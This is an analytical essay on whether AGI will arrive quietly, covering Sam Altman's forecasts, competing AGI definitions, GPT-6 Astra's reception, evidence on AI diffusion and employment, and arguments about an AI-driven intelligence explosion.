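# Will AGI arrive undramatically, with society at first changing little?

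## What Altman predicted, and what "AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Researchers and companies disagree about where the threshold is, and some doubt that the term has an exact meaning. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made building AGI its mission, and in 2023 it wrote that the technology could "elevate humanity". By late 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was making the more modest forecast that AGI would arrive soon and society would at first change very little.

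### The prediction

On the podcast 20VC in late 2024, Altman imagined the world five years later. Technology would be improving remarkably fast, scientists would be making many discoveries across fields, and people would be saying "man, the AGI moment came and went", yet society would have changed "surprisingly little". He used the Turing test as a precedent, Windows Central reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. A machine passes the test when a person exchanging text messages with it cannot tell it from a human. A few years earlier, most people would have denied that computers were about to pass, but they did, and life went on.

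On 4 December 2024, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Altman told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that AGI would come sooner than most people think, "and it will matter much less". According to Heath's report for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Altman thought economic disruption would lag because of "a lot of inertia in society". He said little might change in the first couple of years, and then perhaps a lot would. He added that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment", because he expected "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

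Altman had already made a similar prediction in Davos in January 2024. According to VentureBeat, he said the world would "freak out for two weeks" over AGI and then go back to human things.

As an argument, the prediction has four premises:

1. AGI is a point on a continuum of ability, and developers will soon pass it.
2. Passing it sets off no immediate jump.
3. Inertia in how people live, work and buy delays the effects.
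4. The large change comes later, on the way from AGI to superintelligence.

That list includes two separate reasons to expect a calm arrival. AI may improve smoothly, or society may be slow to use it, and either could be true without the other. For instance, if AI began to speed up AI research, its abilities could improve suddenly while most offices carried on as before.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book popularised the word "superintelligence", uses it for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Altman gave a more concrete definition in December 2025, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He described a system that would do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even a person with AI to help.

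### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard because the system has to work largely by itself and outperform people, while many other definitions only require it to match them. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by tasks, jobs or wages, or whether it includes physical labour, which makes up a large part of paid work.

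The Turing test looks like a weak precedent for AGI as the charter defines it. Employers could do little with a machine just because it had fooled a judge, so it is hardly surprising that little changed when one did. A system that met the charter's definition could take over most paid work. If it still changed little, the only explanation would be that people were slow to use it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale rather than a single threshold for AGI. Their "Levels of AGI" framework rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (99th) up to "superhuman". On this scale, whether AGI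 has arrived depends on which level one picks, which fits Altman's picture of a continuum fairly well.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In an interview for 20VC's *Demis Hassabis*, he defined AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He said that AI still could not keep learning after its training ended (an ability called continual learning), planned poorly over long periods, and could fail at elementary tasks when a user rephrased the question. He still saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and he expected a dramatic arrival, which he likened to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The page for the DealBook recording, The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), similarly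 defines AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Altman quite possibly had a different standard in mind from much of his audience.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against a well-educated adult, who would get 100%. The score covers ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10%, so excellence in mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored about 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

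Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had little patience with milestones of this sort. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed a different benchmark, a world economy growing at 10% a year. The recent rate is about 3%. Nadella's test measures an effect on the world, while the others measure what a system can do. This matters for Altman's prediction because AGI in Nadella's sense, by definition, cannot arrive while the economy carries on much as before.

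Heath wrote that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. To the extent that he is right, Altman's prediction is true partly because "AGI" no longer covers the world-changing part of the old idea, so its arrival will naturally be less dramatic.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its main commercial partner, on terms that would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions. The charter wording was too loose for a contract, and in December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had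 systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Time noted that even then, OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" over whether to declare "sufficient AGI".

In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder, in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, objected that they had not published criteria or said who would sit on the panel, which left the decision with the firms that had most at stake. The arrangement lasted about six months, until OpenAI announced new terms on 27 April 2026. Under these terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and it is hard to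 read it any other way.

Heath thought in 2024 that OpenAI stood to gain from a low bar for AGI. He called the clause an "escape hatch" from an arrangement that OpenAI wanted to leave, and found it convenient that AGI would trigger the clause while superintelligence would not. This is partly persuasive, because an early declaration looks less absurd if the public already believes that AGI is near and not very grand, and even the threat of one is useful in a negotiation. But the profit threshold was high for a company that was losing billions of dollars a year and expected no profit before 2029, and OpenAI gave up the trigger without having used it. A commercial motive might explain why Altman talked AGI down when he did, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about inertia.

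### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was not making a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was no longer a contractual trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thought it had become a marketing term.

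Brockman's account of how AGI arrived does support the continuum premise. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI's founders had expected a single point in time that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

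Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had said much the same in March, but he was then applying a podcast host's test of whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) pointed out that few researchers accept that test, since an AI might build a successful business while lacking many human abilities. In September neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI.

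The case for Astra is strong. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules and goals the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

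Evidence about ordinary work is thinner. The results that the AGI Society collected from OpenAI include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. Results of that kind bear most directly on the charter definition.

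Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus had also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips. Marcus's scientific objection is that such claims mistake high scores for flexibility. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that benchmarks are often gameable and that general intelligence has historically meant coping with the real world. In December 2026 Marcus told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not come in 2027 either, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*).

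Marcus has his own test, drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus granted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, but said he knew of no AI that had done any of the ten, according to a post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. One task is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The AGI Society notes that within days of the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had done this for a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One proof doesn't show that Astra can do this for arbitrary proofs, and a stronger internal model had found this one, but it is no longer obvious that the count is still zero.

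The research firm Forrester thinks Marcus has raised the standard for AGI, since several of his tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies the firm's August 2025 criteria, which define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It finds that Astra barely passes the first of four stages. Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of a game, but lost what it had learned there when the session ended.

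| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? | Could AGI in this sense arrive quietly? |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, first stage | Yes, barely | Yes |
| "Levels of AGI" | Plausibly "competent"; higher levels unproven across the board | Yes, at the lower levels |
| OpenAI's charter | Contested; little direct evidence on most paid work | Only if people are slow to use it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Doubtful, for want of lasting memory | Only if people are slow to use it |
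| Hassabis | No, for want of continual learning | Hassabis expects the opposite |
| Nadella | No | No, by definition |

So on the weak definitions, Altman's forecast has already come true. AGI is here, as the economist Tyler Cowen also holds, and most people's lives have changed little. But this was easy to predict, because a system that keeps what it learns for only one session and needs close supervision was never likely to upend society in its first months. On the strong definitions, AGI has not yet arrived, so the forecast remains untested.

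### What Altman has said since

Altman's later statements do not all fit together. In January 2025, a month after DealBook, he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce, which is hard to reconcile with a couple of quiet years. In the same month he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. By June he had almost stopped treating AGI as the milestone. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", meaning the passage to superintelligence. Yet he thought living through it would feel "impressive but manageable", because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He also wrote that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways but would be unlike any earlier time in other very important ways, a forecast so broad that it is difficult to get wrong.

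In December 2025 Altman declared his original prediction fulfilled. He said AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and had not changed the world that much, although in the long run it would. Brockman later dated AGI's arrival to Astra, about nine months after Altman's remark. Some disagreement over dates is to be expected on a continuum, but it leaves the forecast without an agreed starting point. The quiet "couple of years" would last until the end of 2027 if counted from Altman's remark, or until the autumn of 2028 if counted from Astra.

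His statements from 2026 conflict more sharply. In July he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", using the old term for the point at which AI improves itself and progress may escape control (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026)). In August he told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He had expected disruption soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but it had not come because people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He said the transition would therefore be "smoother and slower", and he was grateful for that (The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*). In December he described humanity as only "on the eve of the singularity" and wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity'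 Is near* (2026).

Altman's August statement is compatible with those from July and December if the technology advances quickly while the economy changes slowly, which is roughly what he had said in 2024. But the July and December statements contradict each other, because the first puts us in the singularity and the second puts us on the eve of it. The "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence has also become much shorter. In 2024 Altman thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (a thousand days is about two years and nine months). By his own later dating, AGI went whooshing by barely a year before the eve of the singularity.

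## Why capable AI may change society slowly

Altman expected inertia to delay the effects of AGI. Economists use the term "diffusion lag" for the time between a technology becoming capable and its changing how most people and firms work. For electricity, the lag lasted decades. Whether AGI would face a similar lag depends on the causes, since a machine that can do most human work might remove some of them itself.

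### Four stages, and the example of electricity

The best-known case for a long lag is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Their claim is mostly about pace, and it rests on separating four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the methods into products. In adoption, people and firms decide to use the products. In adaptation, the last stage, firms reorganise around the technology, and laws and professional norms change to fit it.

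The electrification of factories shows why the last stage can take longest. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electric motors became available, many owners put one large motor where the engine had been, and gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, but this required new premises, new skills and a different idea of how to run a factory. The dynamo dates from the 1870s, and the economic historian Paul David found that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it, as DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. An office that gives its staff a chatbot but otherwise works as before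 is arguably at the same stage as the factories that replaced only the engine.

Later technologies may not take as long. An article from the IMF (2025) compares computing with steam and finds that computing's productivity gains were unprecedented in speed and size, which suggests that societies have become better at exploiting new technology. AI also runs on devices that people already own. But trying a product is much easier than depending on it. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that they used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

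### Where the time goes

Most benchmarks measure how often an AI system succeeds, but a firm that wants to automate a process needs one that works every time. In a talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explained that an AI agent that scores 70% might always succeed at 70% of the tasks, in which case a firm can hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at every task, which would make it close to useless for automation. His team measured reliability separately from accuracy by testing whether agents were consistent, handled small changes in their surroundings, could detect their own failures, and failed in ways that people could fix. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

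Safety slows adoption further. Prospect describes two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples: hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which met far more unusual situations than their developers had anticipated. The cars can also learn some skills only on the road, but nobody can allow them much time there until they are fairly safe.

Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineering. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the coding time to zero and changed nothing else, an engineer could produce at most 50% more. He also often cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists, because AI would be better within five years, but the profession has grown since.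 These examples are good evidence that AI can master a task without replacing the worker, but weaker evidence about AGI, because a system that met the definition in OpenAI's charter could also do most of the other two thirds of the engineer's job.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether AI can outperform people at most economically valuable work depends on the world as well as the AI system. For instance, whether it can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences for businesses or governments, because the obstacles arise after the technology leaves the laboratory. This is persuasive for medicine and other work where using AI requires outside permission, but for a great deal of office work, only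 the employer has to agree.

It is less clear how much of this would hold if AI could improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even then, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the system and better software cannot remove them. In July 2026 Narayanan was more guarded. He said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own better successors. Even in that case, he did not predict sudden unemployment. A new medical treatment would still need clinical trials with thousands of people, often lasting 10–15 years, and he expected the economic transformation to take a couple of decades. The exception matters here because Altman's forecast covers the same period in which AI companies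 hope to achieve self-improvement.

### Cowen and the slow sectors

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, believes AGI has arrived but expects economic growth to rise only modestly. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Earlier that year he had guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. That would be hard to notice in any one year, but after 40 years the economy would be about 22% larger than it would have been without AI.

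His reason is that the economy's slowest sectors limit the rest. AI may make software and media very cheap, but people then spend a larger share of their income on health care, education, housing and government, where change is slow. For example, suppose AI takes over a fifth of all work at no cost, the displaced workers move into the other four fifths, and people want the output of AI and of human workers in fixed proportions. Total output then rises by a quarter and no further, however good the AI becomes at its share of the work. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth.

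The economist Eli Dourado makes a similar argument in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. He expects stagnation to continue, no matter how good the models get, unless governments reform land use, make it easier to build energy and transport projects, and lower the cost of clinical trials.

These arguments depend mainly on the size of the fast sector. Teachers, doctors and planning officials all do cognitive work, so AGI in the strong sense could speed up much of what now counts as slow. If AI could take over half of all work in the example above, output would double. Physical limits and people's reluctance to change the rules would remain, and that reluctance has persisted through many earlier technologies.

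### Acemoglu's calculation

The most influential low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Economic Policy, 2025) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over ten years. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks slightly cheaper raises productivity in the whole economy by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving.

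Acemoglu calculates the share by multiplying two numbers. Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of the economy, and firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within the decade, which gives 4.6%. For the saving, he averages two experiments with early AI tools, one on professional writing and one on customer support, and gets a 27% reduction in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The gain is 4.6% of 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, and his adjusted figure is below 0.53%.

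The formula is sound for small changes, but its result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The first row below uses Acemoglu's assumptions, and the other rows change them one after another.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms profitably automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
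| The same, with twice the saving | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |
| AI does 60% of tasks and cuts their labour cost by 90% | 60% | 48% | 29% |

The last row is a rough version of AGI under the charter definition, and its result is more than 40 times Acemoglu's. That is probably still too low, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. If costs across the economy fell by 29%, the same resources would produce about 40% more. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, so it could not predict explosive growth even if it were coming.

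Acemoglu was forecasting the effects of AI much like that of 2023, and his inputs were reasonable for that purpose. But the calculation is close to circular as an argument that AGI would change little, because it assumes that AI will affect under 5% of the economy. The 23% figure also makes it hard to tell why AI spreads slowly. It comes from a study of when computer vision systems would be worth their cost, which depends on both what AI can do and how expensive it is for each firm to install.

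### Is the diffusion lag an excuse?

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Nadella, thinks that talk of diffusion mostly hides the technology's failings, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he called the diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities" (Patel, 2025). He borrowed the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants become useful to an economy at once, and that AGI could do whatever they do. He thought AGI would be even easier to hire, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned. An employer who had vetted one copy would also know what the next was like, which is never true of human applicants. Patel argued that if AI were at that level, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.

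Patel thought the missing ability was continual learning, which Hassabis also finds lacking. Patel illustrated it with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why people are worth employing. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, and every job contains many such small tasks that change from day to day. A person learns them from a few corrections, but nobody could profitably build a separate training process for each.

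Narayanan suggests a reply in his July talk, where he lists barriers that no new model would remove, such as regulation and the work of connecting AI to existing systems. The comparison with immigrants also supports Patel less than it seems to. A hospital can take on a foreign surgeon because licensing boards, insurers and courts already have procedures for human surgeons, but they have nothing comparable ready for an AI surgeon. Even with those procedures, many foreign-trained doctors wait years for permission to practise.

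But Narayanan's list of barriers also includes poor reliability and a lack of the unwritten knowledge that professionals rely on. A competent new employee is reliable and picks up that knowledge within months. A system that can't do this lacks an ability, and by Hassabis's definition it isn't AGI. Patel is more convincing on these two points, and Narayanan is more convincing on law and liability. Their dispute is therefore partly about what counts as capability. It also leaves open whether AGI could speed up adaptation. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to reorganize around electric motors, but an AI with the skills of a good manager might at least plan such changes for them.

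In November 2026 Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. This reversed his view from December 2025, when he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI.

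Patel (2026) kept his objection to the diffusion lag. Eleven days after announcing the change, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the models' missing learning abilities still limited their productivity, and that people were wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. On this view, the present calm does not show what AGI will do, because AGI has not arrived and will spread quickly when it does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to an earlier version of Patel's argument, expected AI's abilities, its diffusion or both to grow exponentially, making change very uneven and parts of it sudden. This is close to Altman's forecast of a quiet couple of years followed, perhaps, by a lot of change.

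### What has happened so far

The clearest sign of disruption is among young American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 divided by 110 is 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

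Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and they remain when the technology sector is excluded. Both findings make AI a plausible cause of the declines.

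Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that this mismatch is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

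Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, concentrating on June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

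The two results are compatible. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a site manager lowers employment in the exposed occupations without raising unemployment. A survey with relatively few recent graduates could also miss a modest effect. Other American studies also disagree with each other. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), one finds that employment has grown in sectors more exposed to AI, and another finds less early-career hiring in exposed industries, although some of that trend may predate ChatGPT.

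*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbots were already common in these jobs by 2024, so slow adoption can't explain the result. Either the tools of 2023 and 2024 were not much help, or employers had not yet reorganised to benefit from them.

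Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies in which close to 50% of US workers used generative AI. The effect on output looks much smaller. People used it in so few of their working hours that Narayanan's slides put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Narayanan's and Patel's explanations both fit this evidence. If AI is already capable and firms are slow to reorganise, we should see wide but shallow use, small productivity gains and effects that appear first in hiring, since leaving a post unfilled is easier than redesigning a company. If AI still cannot learn a job, we should see the same pattern, because firms would use it for isolated tasks and keep experienced staff for everything else. The age pattern also fits both explanations. Young workers' knowledge comes largely from textbooks, which language models have absorbed, while older workers know things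 that nobody wrote down. Models may lack this unwritten knowledge because of their own limits or because firms have not yet recorded it.

The payroll records end in June 2026 and Fairlie and Wu's survey data in August, so neither covers the period after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the model with which Brockman welcomed the "AGI era". A comparison between firms that use AI heavily and similar firms that do not would be more informative. If heavy users pulled far ahead, the main obstacle would be slow diffusion, and if they gained little even after reorganising, the main obstacle would be the technology itself. Several economists have begun to make such comparisons, but as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, firms that choose to adopt AI differ from others in ways that are hard to separate from the effects of AI.

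## Why AGI might change the world abruptly

People who expect abrupt change usually make one of two forecasts. Some expect AI to speed up AI research, which an AI company can bring about without waiting for other firms to adopt anything. Others expect AI to replace workers in nearly every job, after which the economy will grow many times faster than it does now. Slow adoption is a good objection to forecasts of sudden mass automation but a weak one to forecasts of faster AI research.

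### The AI research feedback loop

AI improves because companies use more computing power and find better software, which gets more out of the same chips. If AI systems could do all the work of finding better software, each improvement would let a company run more of these AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the chips it already had, and they would find further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could keep accelerating even without additional chips. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a period in which the loop produces years of ordinary AI progress in months. Narayanan allowed for something like this when he made an exception for recursive self-improvement.

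Diminishing returns make abrupt change less likely, because later improvements to AI take more effort. Researchers can find each idea only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists some easy ones they have already used, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

According to Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Foundation, whether software progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates even on fixed hardware, and if r is less than 1, it slows down.

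Suppose r = 2 and AI researchers need a year to double the total amount of research done so far. Software efficiency then doubles twice, so the same chips support four times as much research. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much work, but at four times the speed it takes six months. The one after that takes three months, and in principle infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. In practice they would stop sooner, because software can only get so efficient. If r = 0.5 instead, the first year's work raises efficiency by about 41%, so the next doubling of the total takes 17 months and the one after that takes two years.

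Near the threshold, the two cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes 10.5 months if r is 1.2 and nearly 14 months if r is 0.8, so even the company doing the research might not know for some time which case it was in.

Nobody has measured r well. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past research suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes them too high. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from such discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability* adds that cheaper AI is not enough. The share of research tasks that only people can do also has to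 shrink quickly, or those tasks will slow down the rest of the research.

The most serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A thousand brilliant researchers who shared one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if extra research labour is a poor substitute for computing power, useful research effort has a ceiling. An intelligence explosion would then require conditions so favourable that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off. The paper fitted two models to the history of four leading AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one model but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

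There may be ways around this bottleneck, such as drawing better conclusions from small experiments or finding ideas that need no experiments. No one knows how well these would work, but a company with thousands of AI researchers could assign many of them to the search. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, estimates about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

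Research could speed up a great deal even without the loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount of AI thinking available for research is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

### Two scenarios

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trends in computing power and algorithms, added expected gains from giving models better tools and more computing time per problem, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. In his scenario, companies would then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers, make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and reach superintelligence by the end of the 2020s.

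Aschenbrenner expected the public to notice impressive products first. Models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and AI would earn a large technology company $100 billion a year around the same time. The mood in Washington would turn sombre in 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own AGI project, so the decisive research would happen in secret.

He agreed that firms would be slow to integrate the early models, but thought this could make the later jump sharper. A firm has to build software and procedures around a chatbot before it gains much, which can take years. Firms could skip the rest of that work if a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company like a new employee, arrived before they finished. The economy would then go from using little of what AI can do to using a lot of it. The jump would be uneven, since licensing and liability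 would still delay an AI surgeon. But the argument implies that a few years of little change are poor evidence that the following years will also bring little change.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story of the loop at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Most of its writers are at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The multiples in the table compare the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what people would achieve without AI.

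| Date in *AI 2027* | Inside OpenBrain | Speed | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assists researchers | 1.5× | A more reliable agent goes on sale |
| Late 2026 | AI does much of the routine coding | About 2× | Junior programmers struggle; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches the best research engineers | 3× | Nothing, because OpenBrain keeps the model to itself |
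| March 2027 | AI codes better than any person | 4× | Still nothing |
| June–July 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10× | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells a cheap remote worker |
| September 2027 | AI is better at AI research than any person | 50× | Nothing about the new model until a leak in October |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | – | – |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its AI by September 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they are equivalent to 15 million researchers, but a shortage of computing power means that research goes only 50 times faster. AI 2027 describes its timeline as roughly a median guess and says events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

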